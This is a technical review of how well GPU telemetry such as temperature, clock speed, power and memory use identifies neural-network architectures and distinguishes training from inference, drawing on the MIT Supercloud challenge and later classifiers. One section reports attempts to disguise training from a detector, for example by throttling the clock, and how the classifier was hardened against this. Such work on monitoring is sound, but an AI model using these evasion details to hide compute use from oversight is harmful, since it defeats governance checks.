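Suppose a GPU has a thermal time constant of 30 seconds and a thermal resistance of 0.1 °C per watt, and its power varies over a 200 W range. If the power changes very slowly, the temperature varies by 20 °C. If the power cycle repeats every second, as it might with training steps, the temperature varies by only 0.1 °C, which is too small to see in nvidia-smi because it shows whole degrees. With a five-minute cycle, the temperature still varies by 17 °C, and each peak comes about 27 seconds after the power peak. Training steps should therefore not be visible in temperature readings, but checkpoints or validation phases that are minutes apart may be.

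### The time constant

The assumed thermal resistance is realistic. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) measured V100s drawing close to 300 W while running a matrix multiplication. Their median temperature was 46 °C on a water-cooled cluster and 66 °C on an air-cooled one. If the water was at 20 °C and the air at 25 °C, the resistances were about 0.09 and 0.14 °C per watt.

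The time constant is harder to find. *Thermal Analysis of 3D GPU-Memory Architectures with Boron Nitride Interposer* (2025) simulates a GPU packaged with its memory, and the hottest spot levels off after about 10 seconds. A block completes 95 percent of its temperature change in three time constants, so this suggests a time constant near 3 seconds, though the result comes from a simulated package rather than a working server.

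In *A Physics-Aware Framework for Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting of AI Data Centers*, AlShaikh Saleh, Chawla and colleagues (2026) fitted a model with one block for the GPU and one for its memory to the MIT Supercloud data. Multiplying the GPU block's heat capacity by its thermal resistance to the air gives a time constant of about three hours. The fit describes many GPUs together, not one, and its GPU block stores as much heat per degree as 14 tonnes of copper. The data lack the room temperature, so the researchers assumed 27 °C, the lowest reading.

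The choice between 3 and 30 seconds matters most for fast rhythms. With the same resistance and the same 200 W swing, the model gives these temperature swings:

| Period of the power swing | Time constant 3 s | Time constant 30 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.1 °C | 0.1 °C |
| 10 seconds | 9.4 °C | 1.1 °C |
| 1 minute | 19 °C | 6.1 °C |
| 5 minutes | 20 °C | 17 °C |

A real GPU has several time constants, because the small chip warms quickly and the cooling system slowly. *HeatCache* (2026) models a liquid-cooled GPU as four blocks in a row: chip, package, coolant and radiator. To fit the model, an operator holds the GPU at idle, steps it up to high power and back down, and logs power and temperature throughout. Repeating this on an air-cooled server would give a measured value to replace the assumed 30 seconds. Fast power rhythms would probably cause smaller temperature swings than the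 3-second column suggests, because only part of the total thermal resistance lies between the chip and its package.

### What temperature can add to power

Because temperature changes slowly, it depends partly on what the GPU did before the monitoring window began. For example, two GPUs in 25 °C air might both draw 300 W during the window. With the illustrative constants from above, one that has drawn 300 W for the past hour stays at 55 °C. The other drew 100 W until the window opened, so it starts at 35 °C and reaches 48 °C after 30 seconds and 54 °C after 90. Their power readings are identical, but a classifier that receives only a minute of data can tell from the temperatures that the second GPU has just started heavy work. An operator who has stored the earlier power readings could already tell this from those readings.

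Temperature may also fill gaps in the power record. The built-in power sensor on the A100 and H100 misses most of the run time, but the heat from the missed periods still warms the chip. Because temperature smooths out changes in power, it can only show the average power.

A separate memory temperature could show where the heat comes from, since a memory-bound job should use more of its power in the memory chips. The effect may be small, because in the fit by AlShaikh Saleh and colleagues, the thermal resistance between GPU and memory is less than a third of the resistance from either to the air. Heat therefore passes easily between them and evens out their temperatures. Their model also fixes the GPU's share of the power at 51 percent, so it can't show how that share differs between workloads.

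In one direct comparison, temperature did not help distinguish programs that power could not. Taneja, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Hot Pixels*, ran six small programs, each of which repeated a single arithmetic operation, such as integer addition or floating-point division. On an NVIDIA RTX 3060, the six fell into the same groups by temperature as by power. The two kinds of addition, for example, were indistinguishable by either measure.

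### Cooling, position and neighbours

The thermal equation also shows the main weakness of temperature as a signal: one extra degree of air temperature adds one degree to the reading, whatever the GPU is running. Sinha and colleagues measured how much readings differ when the workload doesn't. They ran the same matrix multiplication on more than 90 percent of the GPUs in each of several clusters:

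| Cluster | GPU | Cooling | Temperatures under the same workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longhorn | V100 | Air | Median 66 °C, range over 30 °C |
| Vortex | V100 | Water | Median 46 °C, middle half within 10 °C |
| Summit | V100 | Water | 40 to 62 °C |
| Frontera | RTX 5000 | Mineral oil | Median 76 °C, middle half within 4 °C |

At 0.1 °C per watt, a temperature difference of 30 °C corresponds to 300 W, the V100's entire power limit. Two identical GPUs on Longhorn running the same work could therefore differ more in temperature than an idle GPU and a fully loaded one.

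Some of this variation comes from a GPU's position inside its server. In the H200 machines that *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) examines, air flows from front to back, and the rear GPUs run hotter even at idle. During training, the gap reached 27 percent in extreme cases and persisted throughout. *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* (2024) covers 48 air-cooled machines with four GPUs each. At full power, the GPUs in one position ran about 9 percent hotter on average than those in another, possibly because they drew in hot air from neighbouring GPUs.

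A neighbouring GPU running someone else's job could have the same effect. Sinha and colleagues reserved whole machines to prevent this, and left the effect of the previous job on the same GPU for later work. Readings on a shared cloud server may therefore vary even more than theirs.

A classifier can easily mistake temperature differences caused by a GPU's position or surroundings for properties of the workload. Suppose a researcher runs all training jobs on eight GPUs and all inference jobs on a single GPU at the cool front of the chassis. High average temperature would then predict training, but partly because of where the jobs ran. If the training jobs ran on hot afternoons and the inference jobs at night, temperature would reflect the time of day. To detect such errors, the researcher has to test the classifier on machines and days absent from the training data, and run every class of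 workload in every position. Using the change in temperature within a time window instead of the temperature itself would remove a constant offset, but not the effect of a change in room temperature or in a neighbouring GPU's workload.

Temperature is useful for learning about the machine. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) ranks telemetry signals as early signs of GPU failure. Power ranks first, memory temperature second, GPU temperature third and the core clock tenth. The method compares each GPU with others running the same task on the same host, in groups of up to eight, to distinguish a failing card from a change in the workload.

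Room temperature also affects the power reading, because a warmer chip leaks more current. *Optimizing performance per watt on GPUs in High Performance Computing* (2014) fits a curve to one GPU's power at fixed clock speeds. According to that curve, warming the chip from 30 to 90 °C adds about 17 W to a draw of 150 to 180 W for the same workload.

### When the core clock moves

What the core clock reflects depends on which limit the GPU has reached:

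| Situation | What the core clock does | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Falls to a low speed | The absence of work |
| Busy, below all limits | Rises to its highest permitted speed (boost) | Only that the GPU is active |
| At the power limit | Falls until the draw fits the limit | How much power the work needs per clock tick |
| At the temperature limit | Falls until the chip stops getting hotter | The workload and the cooling together |
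| Fixed by the operator | Stays at the chosen speed | The operator's setting |

The V100 GPUs on Longhorn had a maximum clock speed of 1,530 MHz. Matrix multiplication pushed them to their 300 W power limit, and they ran at 1,300 to 1,440 MHz. The clock mostly stayed near 1,530 MHz when they trained the image network ResNet-50 or the language model BERT, and when they ran a molecular simulation or a graph-analysis program. On these GPUs, clock speed could distinguish an intense matrix multiplication from the other four programs, but it couldn't reliably distinguish an image network from a language model, or either from a simulation. Median power was about 40 W lower for BERT than for ResNet-50.

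At the power limit, all heavy workloads draw about the same power, so clock speed replaces power as the signal of how demanding each one is. Taneja and colleagues observed this on an AMD RX 6600, which reached its 100 W limit. Their three least demanding programs ran at about 2.5 GHz and the other three at 2.35, 2.25 and 2.16 GHz.

They also ran floating-point division and multiplication on the GPU of Apple's M1 chip in computers with different cooling, which shows that the useful signal can depend on the fan:

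| Computer | Temperature (division / multiplication) | Clock | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Air, no fan | 92 / 92 °C | 0.89 / 0.96 GHz | 5.1 / 5.4 W |
| Mac Mini, with fan | 64 / 59 °C | 1.28 / 1.28 GHz | 11.9 / 10.5 W |

On the computer without a fan, both programs drove the chip to its temperature limit, so they differed in clock speed but not in temperature. The computer with a fan ran both at the same clock speed, but at different temperatures. The program with the higher power reading on one computer had the lower reading on the other. A classifier trained on either computer would therefore have learned the wrong rule for the other.

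Clock speed also varies between individual chips of the same model. Sinha and colleagues compared two V100s running the same kernel at 44 °C and about the same power. One had a median clock of 1,327 MHz and the other 1,440 MHz, because the first needed more power at any given speed. A threshold between those values would misclassify the two runs as different workloads.

When several GPUs train a network together, their clock speeds can also depend on how the developer divides the network among them. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* reports that larger batches on H200s raised peak power and lowered clocks in runs that split each layer across many GPUs. In runs that gave each GPU a different group of layers, larger batches made the GPUs wait for one another more often, and the average clock rose. *Lit Silicon* (Kurzynski, 2025) found that hotter GPUs in a machine run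 slower during language-model training and hold back the cooler ones.

### A clock that someone has set

If an operator fixes the clock at one speed for all jobs, the reading is constant and provides no information about the workload. If different clusters use different fixed speeds, the reading identifies the cluster.

In an older study, *A Data-Driven Frequency Scaling Approach for Deadline-aware Energy Efficient Scheduling* (2020), one clock never changed and the experimenters controlled another. Ilager, Muralidhar and colleagues ran twelve programs, including matrix multiplication, medical imaging and molecular dynamics, on NVIDIA's Tesla P100. They ran the programs at every second one of the P100's 62 core clock speeds, which range from 544 to 1,328 MHz. They then used boosted trees to predict energy use and run time from the clocks and more than 100 profiler readings, and scored each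 feature by how much the prediction error changed without it.

The core clock ranked second for predicting energy, behind SM utilization. The memory clock had no influence because the P100 has only one memory speed. For run time, the core clock wasn't among the top 20 features, probably because run time varied far more between programs than between clock speeds for the same program.

Despite its second place, the clock alone contains practically no information about which program is running, because Ilager and colleagues ran the programs over the same range of speeds. It could still help in combination with power. A draw of 150 W at a low clock indicates more activity per cycle than 150 W at a high clock, and a classifier given only power can't distinguish the two.

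### Classifiers that include these signals

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well temperature or clock readings alone identify a neural network, or how much they add to power readings. The programs in the RTX 3060 and RX 6600 experiments each repeated one operation, so they were much simpler than a neural network. Taneja and colleagues also report high accuracy in identifying websites from the clock and power readings of Apple GPUs, but they used both signals together.

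The MIT Supercloud benchmark has two temperature series but no clock speeds, so it can't be used to measure how much clock speed helps identify a workload. Some events in the data are also hard to interpret without clock speeds. AlShaikh Saleh and colleagues treat sudden power drops of more than 15 percent as throttling, the automatic slowdown when a chip reaches a limit, although the chips never reached the 80 to 90 °C at which heat would trigger it. A job that moves from arithmetic-heavy to memory-heavy kernels could produce the same drop while GPU utilization stays high. A simultaneous fall in clock speed would be evidence of throttling.

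Rahman and Tajdari compute 13 features each from temperature and the two clocks, which make up 39 of their 166 features. They don't report an ablation or the accuracy of any of these signals alone. To separate training from inference, they remove the absolute levels of clocks, power and memory so that the classifier doesn't learn the typical values of particular GPUs.

The researchers also tried to disguise training by throttling the GPU's clock. A classifier trained only on ordinary workloads classified 36 percent of these runs correctly. After they added examples of other disguises, but not clock throttling, to its training data, it classified 98.2 percent correctly. Lowering the clock also lowers power and lengthens every training step, so the initial failure doesn't show that the classifier relied on the clock reading itself.

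## Which signals tell one neural network from another

The MIT Supercloud challenge is the main experiment on recognizing architectures from coarse counters. Tang and colleagues labeled 3,430 training jobs for it, and their best classifier identified the correct architecture out of 26 in 93 percent of the one-minute test windows. They didn't test the seven GPU series separately, so the only clues to each signal's contribution are how they summarized the readings and a ranking of features.

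### The 26 architectures

| Family | Architectures | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net (image networks that label every pixel) | 9 | 1,431 |
| VGG | 3 | 560 |
| Inception | 2 | 484 |
| ResNet | 6 | 463 |
| BERT and DistilBERT (language models) | 2 | 361 |
| Graph networks | 4 | 131 |

A classifier that always guessed the most common architecture would be right for about 7 percent of the jobs.

Some of these families are easy to separate for reasons that have little to do with the networks. According to the notes MIT published with the data, the VGG, ResNet and Inception jobs ran TensorFlow code and trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The U-Nets used code and data from a project on storm images. A classifier could therefore tell a U-Net from a VGG by the software or by how the program loads its images.

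That shortcut doesn't explain the accuracy. Twenty of the 26 architectures are versions within four families, and the versions of a family share their code and data. A classifier that always recognized the family and then guessed its most common version would be right for 1,210 of the 3,430 jobs, or 35 percent. To reach 93 percent, it also has to tell VGG-16 from VGG-19 and one U-Net from another. The U-Nets have names such as U3-32 and U5-128, which probably give their depth and width. Memory use should help distinguish them if the batch size was fixed.

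Tang and colleagues don't report the accuracy for each architecture. The four graph networks make up less than 4 percent of the jobs, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and still score 96 percent.

### From 3,780 readings to 28 numbers

Each window contains 540 readings from each of the seven series, about nine per second. That makes a table $M$ with 540 rows and 7 columns, or 3,780 numbers. Tang and colleagues reduce it in three steps:

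1. They standardize the readings, which means subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. A standardized power reading of 1 is one standard deviation above average power.
2. They multiply the table by its own transpose. For every pair of series $j$ and $k$, this multiplies the two readings taken at the same moment and adds up the 540 products:

$$(M^\top M)_{jk} = \sum_{t=1}^{540} z_{tj}\,z_{tk}$$

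3. The result is a 7 × 7 table in which the entry for power and temperature equals the entry for temperature and power. They keep one copy of each, which leaves 7 entries that pair a series with itself and 21 that pair two different series.

Tang and colleagues call the 7 entries variances and the 21 entries covariances. A covariance is positive when two series tend to be above their averages at the same time, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.

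The reduction discards the order of the readings. Shuffling the 540 rows of a standardized window would give the same 28 numbers, so the 93 percent doesn't depend on the rhythm of the training step or on any sequence of phases.

The 28 numbers are also partly redundant, because memory free nearly duplicates memory used. After standardization, one series is nearly the negative of the other. Thirteen of the 28 numbers involve at least one of these two series, and only six of those thirteen would remain if one series were dropped.

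### Accuracy at different points in a job

Tang and colleagues cut windows from the first minute of each series, the middle minute, and a random minute. They drew the random minute five times to make five datasets. Besides the 28 numbers, they tried principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses the 3,780 readings while keeping as much of their variation as possible. They also trained LSTMs, neural networks that process a series in order. The table gives the percentage of test windows that each classifier labeled correctly.

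| Classifier and input | Start | Middle | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 28 numbers | 81.8 | 93.0 | 90.0–90.9 |
| Random forest, PCA | 83.2 | 89.8 | 85.6–86.7 |
| Support vector machine, 28 numbers | 67.2 | 73.2 | 70.6–71.7 |
| Support vector machine, PCA | 82.1 | 80.8 | 75.3–76.8 |
| Simplest LSTM, all readings in order | 82.6 | 92.1 | 90.8 (one dataset) |

The LSTM scored within about a point of the forest given 28 numbers, although only the LSTM could use the order of the readings. The forest's results vary by 0.9 points between the five random datasets, so neither model is clearly better. Either the order adds little to the 28 numbers, or this LSTM was too simple or had too little data to use it. Tang and colleagues expect that more data and better tuning would improve the neural networks.

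A support vector machine, which separates classes with smooth boundaries instead of a series of tests, scores 73 percent with the same 28 numbers, compared with 93 percent for a random forest. So a low score for one signal with one classifier would be weak evidence that the signal is uninformative.

Nearly every classifier does worst on the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs spend this time loading and preparing data, which may look the same whatever the network. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain the results, because a classifier that learned only the family would get about 35 percent, and the forest still gets 82 percent. Many jobs must already show something specific to their architecture within the first minute, perhaps because they have started to train by then. Operators can classify jobs more accurately by waiting a few minutes.

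### The top three features

The only published ranking of signals on these data comes from an XGBoost model. Tang and colleagues trained it on the 28 numbers from the first random dataset, where it reached 88.47 percent after 40 rounds of boosting. The random forest got 90.05 percent on the same dataset. The XGBoost model made almost no errors on its training data, and they conclude that it was overfitting. They list its three most important features:

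- the covariance between "GPU % Utilization and CPU % Utilization"
- the variance of GPU utilization
- the variance of power draw

The top feature's label probably names CPU utilization by mistake. Tang and colleagues describe the challenge datasets as containing only GPU data, and CPU utilization is not among the seven series they list. The cluster logs CPU utilization only every ten seconds, so a one-minute window would have about six CPU readings to match with 540 GPU readings. The most likely intended series is memory utilization, because it is next to GPU utilization in the data and is also a percentage. But the label could refer to any of the other series, and the paper doesn't give enough information to tell which. GPU utilization appears in two of the top three features and power in one.

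The ranking is weak evidence for other reasons too. Tang and colleagues give no scores, so the third feature may be far ahead of the fourth or practically tied with it. Importance scores also divide credit between overlapping features, so memory used may be missing from the top three only because its information is spread over thirteen overlapping numbers.

### A variance that may contain the level

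A variance normally measures only how far readings spread around their own mean. The printed formula, $M^\top M$, does not subtract the mean of each window. If a series has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ within a window, in standardized units, then the entry that pairs it with itself is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{540} z_t^2 = 540\,(m^2 + s^2)$$

The level enters through $m$ and the shape through $s$, and the sum mixes them. As an invented example, take a dataset in which power averages 150 W with a standard deviation of 60 W:

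| Power during the window | $m$ | $s$ | Printed formula | With the window's mean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 240 W | 1.5 | 0 | 1,215 | 0 |
| Constant at 60 W | −1.5 | 0 | 1,215 | 0 |
| Half the time 240 W, half the time 60 W | 0 | 1.5 | 1,215 | 1,215 |

The printed formula gives the same "variance of power draw" for all three windows, although one job is under heavy load, one is nearly idle and one alternates between the two. Other entries, such as the one for power and memory used, may separate them.

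Standardizing each window separately would also have removed the mean, but Tang and colleagues very likely didn't do that. It would have given every window in which power varied at all the same power variance, and a feature that is the same for nearly all jobs could not have ranked third, as power variance did in their ranking.

If the program follows the printed formula, the top three features may reflect how busy the GPU was and how much power it drew, rather than how much these readings fluctuated. If it uses a standard covariance function, which subtracts the means, they reflect only the fluctuation. Reading the challenge code, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MIT Supercloud Data Center Challenge Workload Classification Challenge, v1.0*, would show which method the program uses. A simple check is to add the same constant to all the standardized power readings in a window and see whether the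 power variance changes.

Whether the means were removed matters most for memory used. A job's memory allocation usually stays flat for a whole minute, so removing the means would leave its variance and all its covariances close to zero. The forest would then have reached 93 percent accuracy with almost no information about how much memory each job held, which would suggest that utilization and power are surprisingly informative. With the printed formula, thirteen of the 28 numbers contain information about the amount of memory, and some of the accuracy may come from them.

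The amount of memory used probably can't distinguish all the architectures. TensorFlow claims nearly all of a card's memory by default, so unless the benchmark code changed that setting, the eleven VGG, ResNet and Inception networks would all show about the same memory reading. The classifier would then have to separate them by utilization, power and temperature.

### Summaries of the whole run

Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used the same jobs and the same seven series, but summarized each run from beginning to end. They cut every series into 100 or 1,000 windows of equal length and made one version of the data from the window means and another from the window standard deviations. A further version contained the strongest frequencies of the whole series. For comparison, they also took 100 or 1,000 consecutive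 readings from the start, the middle or a random point. They compressed each version with PCA and trained support vector machines, random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers on the results.

In every comparison, the best classifier used either the window means or the window standard deviations and correctly classified at least 95 percent of the test series. The frequencies came a close second. The best result with consecutive readings was 90 percent, from the middle of the run. The 95 percent result meets the challenge's goal, as reported in MIT News' *Taking a magnifying glass to data center operations*.

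Weiss and colleagues put the gain over earlier work at 5 percentage points. That is fair relative to other classifiers that use PCA, since Tang and colleagues' forest also got about 90 percent with PCA in the middle of the run. The gain over the 93.0 percent from the 28 numbers is only about 2 points.

In a ten-minute job divided into 100 windows, each window lasts six seconds. A window's mean shows the signal's average level but not the individual training steps. The sequence of 100 means shows how that level changes as the job loads data, trains, validates and finishes. The standard deviations show how strongly the signal fluctuates within each window, but not its level.

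Weiss and colleagues never combined means with standard deviations, so one kind of summary is enough for 95 percent accuracy. In the text, they report only that one or the other did better each time, not the accuracy of each, so we can't conclude that level and shape are each sufficient. The two summaries also don't fully separate level from shape. A reading that can't go above 100 percent has little room to fluctuate when its mean is high. At a mean of 99 percent, for example, its standard deviation can't be more than about 10 points. Utilization's standard deviation therefore partly reflects its level, and a sequence of 100 means also has a shape.

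The standard deviation of memory used is close to zero in most windows, except when the program allocates its memory. If the standard deviations of all the series do reach 95 percent on their own, the fluctuations of the other series must identify most architectures without help from the memory allocation. That would agree with the XGBoost ranking, in which utilization and power come first.

At ten readings per second, 100 consecutive readings cover about 10 seconds and 1,000 cover about 100 seconds, yet the best accuracy from the middle of the run was 90 percent for both. This suggests that whatever identifies the network in that part of the run is already visible within about ten seconds. Using readings from across the whole run raised accuracy to 95 percent.

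An operator can compute a summary of the whole run only after the job has ended, which is too late for scheduling or for stopping a prohibited job. Weiss and colleagues name early classification as future work. Window length also grows with run time, so a window in a ten-hour job lasts six minutes. Longer windows contain more kinds of variation, so the standard deviations may partly reflect how long the job ran, which depends on the user's settings as well as on the network.

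Each of these classifiers used all seven series. PCA also combined the series before classification, so inspecting a classifier wouldn't easily show which ones mattered.

### GPUs from the same job

Both MIT experiments may have a flaw that would raise all of their accuracies. Many of the jobs used several GPUs, and each GPU produced its own series with the same label. Weiss and colleagues had 19,481 series from 3,430 jobs, an average of 5.7 per job. They split these series at random into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing, with the same share of each architecture in both sets. Tang and colleagues also made an 80/20 split. Neither team mentions keeping all the series from one job in the same set.

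If they didn't, most test series had a sibling in the training data, which is to say a series from another GPU in the same job. For a series from a job with $k$ GPUs, the probability of at least one sibling in the training data is about

$$1 - 0.2^{\,k-1}$$

The chance that a test series has a sibling (another series from the same job) in the training data is 0 if the job used one GPU, 80 percent if it used two and 99 percent if it used four. The overall share of test series with a sibling there can't be low, because there are so many more series than jobs. Even if as many jobs as possible had used one GPU, only about 3,430 of the 19,481 series would have no sibling. The rest would belong to very large jobs and almost certainly have a sibling in the training data. However the GPUs were divided among the jobs, at least 82 percent of the test series would, on average, have a sibling there.

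GPUs that train one network together usually run the same program at the same time, so their telemetry series can be nearly identical. On the Polaris supercomputer, Cornelius and colleagues found that jobs tend to read and write GPU memory similarly on all their nodes. If series from the same job appear in both the training and test data, a classifier could recognize the job instead of the network.

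Some signals would benefit from this more than others. The table is based on how the counters work, because nobody has measured the effect on these data.

| Signal | What GPUs in one job have in common | Likely benefit from siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Memory used and free | Nearly the same allocation for the whole run, set by the network and the batch size | Large, wherever the features include the level |
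| GPU and memory utilization | The same stalls, validation phases and checkpoints at the same times | Large for summaries of whole runs |
| Power | The same pattern, with differences in level between cards | Moderate to large |
| Temperature | The same hour and room, but different positions and coolers | Moderate |

Suppose two jobs train the same VGG with batch sizes of 32 and 64, in software that claims memory only as needed. They use different amounts of memory, and a classifier that has learned one amount might not recognize the other. But if the training and test sets both include GPUs from each job, the classifier can memorize both amounts.

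The problem may also explain some of the differences in accuracy. Middle windows from the GPUs of one job cover the same minute, while random windows may come from different minutes, so the middle windows resemble each other more. That might explain part of the gap between 93 percent accuracy on middle windows and 90 to 91 percent on random ones. The random windows also include some from the start and end of jobs, which would lower accuracy even if the split were sound. Summaries of whole runs make GPUs from the same job even easier to match, because every pause appears at the same place in each of them. Some of the improvement from 90 to 95 percent could therefore come from recognizing jobs rather than architectures.

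On the other hand, the jobs in each class may be so alike that splitting the data by job would change the accuracy little. The MIT team created the labeled data by running standard networks repeatedly, and most architectures have more than 100 jobs. If those jobs used the same settings, a test series would have close matches in the training data even if no other series from its own job were there. In that case, the accuracy under a split by job would still not show that the classifier recognizes the same network with a user's own settings.

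Readers can check this with the full dataset, but not with the prepared challenge files, which contain the readings, labels and model names without job numbers. In the full dataset, Samsi and colleagues recorded an anonymized job number, the machine and the GPU's position with every reading. They still offer the data for download from Amazon's cloud.

### Results for single signals

No publication appears to report how accurate a classifier is on the MIT data when it uses only one sensor, or how much accuracy falls when one sensor is removed. Tang and colleagues raise the idea of excluding features that don't affect accuracy, but leave it as an open question. Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues (2025) mention in *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force*, an update on the challenge, that dozens of undergraduates developed new techniques, including some for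 workload classification, in short courses at MIT, but they give no accuracies.

The correlations between the signals give some basis for guessing what such a test would find. Samsi and colleagues averaged each series over each job and computed rank correlations between the averages. Power, GPU utilization, memory utilization and both temperatures were highly correlated with each other, while memory used showed little correlation with any of them. If the classifier relied on levels, removing one of the five correlated signals would therefore probably reduce accuracy only slightly, because the other four could replace it. Removing both memory-allocation series would take away a level that no other signal supplies, and the effect on accuracy would depend on how much allocation differs between architectures. These correlations cover all kinds of jobs on the cluster and only their averages, so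 they don't predict what would happen to a classifier that relies on fluctuations.

*InferNet* (2023), the nearest published experiment, used different data and a profiler. It trained classifiers to identify a network's architecture from 849 features in three groups: GPU kernels, calls to the programming interface, and system-level metrics. With all the features, most of the classifiers, including a random forest, were at least 96 percent accurate on a separate test set. They did about as well with only the kernel features. With only the system-level metrics, the random forest's accuracy fell to 61.3 percent on the test set, although it was 100 percent on the training data.

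This result suggests caution about the MIT accuracies. System-level readings resemble coarse counters more than kernel records do, and here a classifier trained on them fit its training data perfectly but misclassified much of the test data. The result doesn't directly contradict the MIT findings, because the features summarize a profile and may omit the fluctuations that helped in the MIT experiments. In the same study, removing the features for memory-management operations, such as copying data from the host to the GPU, lowered most classifiers' accuracy by no more than 1 percentage point. Those features describe data transfers, so this doesn't show that the amount of memory allocated is dispensable as a signal.

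A proper ablation on the MIT data would take little compute. Removing one signal from the 7 × 7 table leaves 21 of the 28 numbers, and removing both memory signals leaves 15. Testing power alone would need richer features, such as the 100 window means and 100 standard deviations that Weiss and colleagues computed, because the table contains only one number for power by itself. Running each version twice, once with the series split at random and once with all series from a job kept together, would also show how much each signal's accuracy depends on having series from the same job in both the training and test sets.

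## Which signals tell training from inference

Rahman and Tajdari report that a random forest can tell training from all other GPU work with 98.2 percent accuracy, using nine coarse counters sampled once a second. They never tested a counter on its own or removed one, so their results support only indirect conclusions about individual signals.

### Nine counters and 166 features

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip with 6 GB of memory to the B200 with 192 GB. Of the 867 training runs, 446 are ordinary training, and in the other 421 the researchers tried to disguise the training as something else. The ordinary runs include small image and language networks, models with 7 to 70 billion parameters split over several GPUs, and adapter fine-tuning. Of the 352 inference runs, 264 use language models.

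The recordings contain 445,310 readings of the nine counters, or about five minutes per run. Rahman and Tajdari cut them into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and computed 166 features for each:

| Group | Features | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | 117 | 13 for each counter: mean, minimum, maximum, four percentiles, range, interquartile range, standard deviation, coefficient of variation, skewness and kurtosis |
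| Autocorrelations | 15 | Utilization, power and memory, each compared with its own values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier |
| Other features | 34 | Combinations of counters, growth in memory used, rhythm of the power draw, and idle time |

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Skewness measures how lopsided the readings are, and kurtosis measures how much the extreme readings stand out.

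The published feature list names only 11 of the last 34 features. Three combine readings: power divided by utilization, total PCIe traffic, and utilization relative to either the SM clock or SM activity (the name, "utilization per SM%", is ambiguous). Four describe how memory use grows, including the change in the first 30 seconds and the time until it levels off. One describes periodic changes in power. The other three measure the share of time the GPU is active, the share it is idle, and how often utilization switches between the two.

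Some of these features are less informative than their names suggest. The rhythm feature is called "epoch periodicity", but an epoch, one pass through all the training data, can take hours. A 30-second window with one reading per second can only show periods between 2 and 30 seconds. Rahman and Tajdari also mention cumulative energy, which in windows of equal length is the mean power times a constant. If they count it from the start of the job instead, it partly measures how long the job has been running.

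### What the 98.2 percent covers

The pooled test uses 30-second windows from all nine GPU models. Its question is binary: is this GPU training a network or not?

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | Share of all windows with the right label |
| Precision | 97.4% | Share of windows labeled "training" that are training |
| Recall | 98.9% | Share of training windows that the classifier finds |
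| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Share of other windows that it wrongly labels "training" |

About 62 percent of the runs are training, so a classifier that labeled every run as training would be right that often. Precision depends on this share and would be lower on a cluster where training is rare.

The test behind these results must have included at least 413 disguised runs, although Rahman and Tajdari introduce the results as a baseline without disguised workloads. They report 1,396 test runs in a footnote, and the dataset has only 983 undisguised runs. In their abstract, they correctly describe the figure as accuracy "across the whole corpus".

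As a result, sources describe the same number differently. The documentation for *WorkloadTruth*, an open-source tool that labels GPU jobs from telemetry, gives 98.2 percent as the accuracy on undisguised workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp describe it as the mean accuracy on kinds of disguise absent from the training data, but Rahman and Tajdari report 92.2 percent for that measure.

It is unclear whether the disguised runs raise or lower the pooled figure. Rahman and Tajdari report 100 percent accuracy both on new undisguised runs, when the training data cover all nine GPUs, and on disguised runs, when the training data include the same kind of disguise. If both results applied to the pooled test, its accuracy would also be 100 percent, so the perfect scores must come from a different procedure, perhaps one that classifies each run once instead of classifying each window.

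The split between training and test data is sounder than in the MIT experiments, because all windows from a run go into the same set. But most workloads ran several times, so the pooled test mainly measures whether the classifier recognizes a new run of a workload in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari also don't say whether an eight-GPU job counts as one run or eight. If it counts as eight, data from the same job could end up in both sets.

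In a more demanding test, the classifier trains on all but one of the ordinary workloads and then classifies the one left out, repeating this for each workload. Its accuracy averages 97.6 percent, which is only slightly below the pooled figure and is the better estimate for undisguised jobs. But the average covers about 90 workloads, so it could be this high even if the classifier always got two of them wrong. Some of the held-out workloads are also very similar to ones in the training data. For example, the inference runs include several sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5, so when one size is left out, the classifier has still trained on the others.

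The inference data also lack servers with many simultaneous users, a gap that Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge. Such a server is probably harder to distinguish from training than a script that sends one request at a time. The listed categories of ordinary training runs don't include reinforcement learning. For a language model, that kind of training alternates between generating text and updating the weights, so much of the job is inference.

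### Levels first, then shape

For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari propose two random forests in a row:

1. The first decides whether the job is AI or something else. It receives all the features.
2. If the job is AI, the second decides whether it is training or inference. It doesn't receive the levels of memory, power and clocks.

Levels should help with the first decision because large neural networks need a lot of memory. A language model with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of 16-bit weights in both training and inference, while a miner or a small simulation may need very little memory. Power and utilization levels identify idle GPUs, and 34 of the 185 non-AI runs are on idle GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari write that this decision "leans heavily" on levels, but they don't measure how much. A simulation can also fill a GPU's memory, so how much levels help depends on which programs are in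 the data.

The same levels are a poor guide to the second decision, because both classes can have almost any level. The levels also depend on the GPU. Ten gigabytes is more memory than the laptop chip has, but only about 5 percent of a B200's. If most examples of training workloads came from large GPUs, a forest could learn to treat high memory use as a sign of training and mislabel a large inference server.

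The relative variation and timing of power draw can match across GPUs even when the power levels differ. Suppose a job makes a small GPU alternate between 60 and 100 W and a large GPU between 300 and 500 W. The means are 80 and 400 W, so a threshold on mean power that works for one won't work for the other. But the coefficient of variation is 0.25 on both, and the autocorrelations are identical because the two series rise and fall at the same times.

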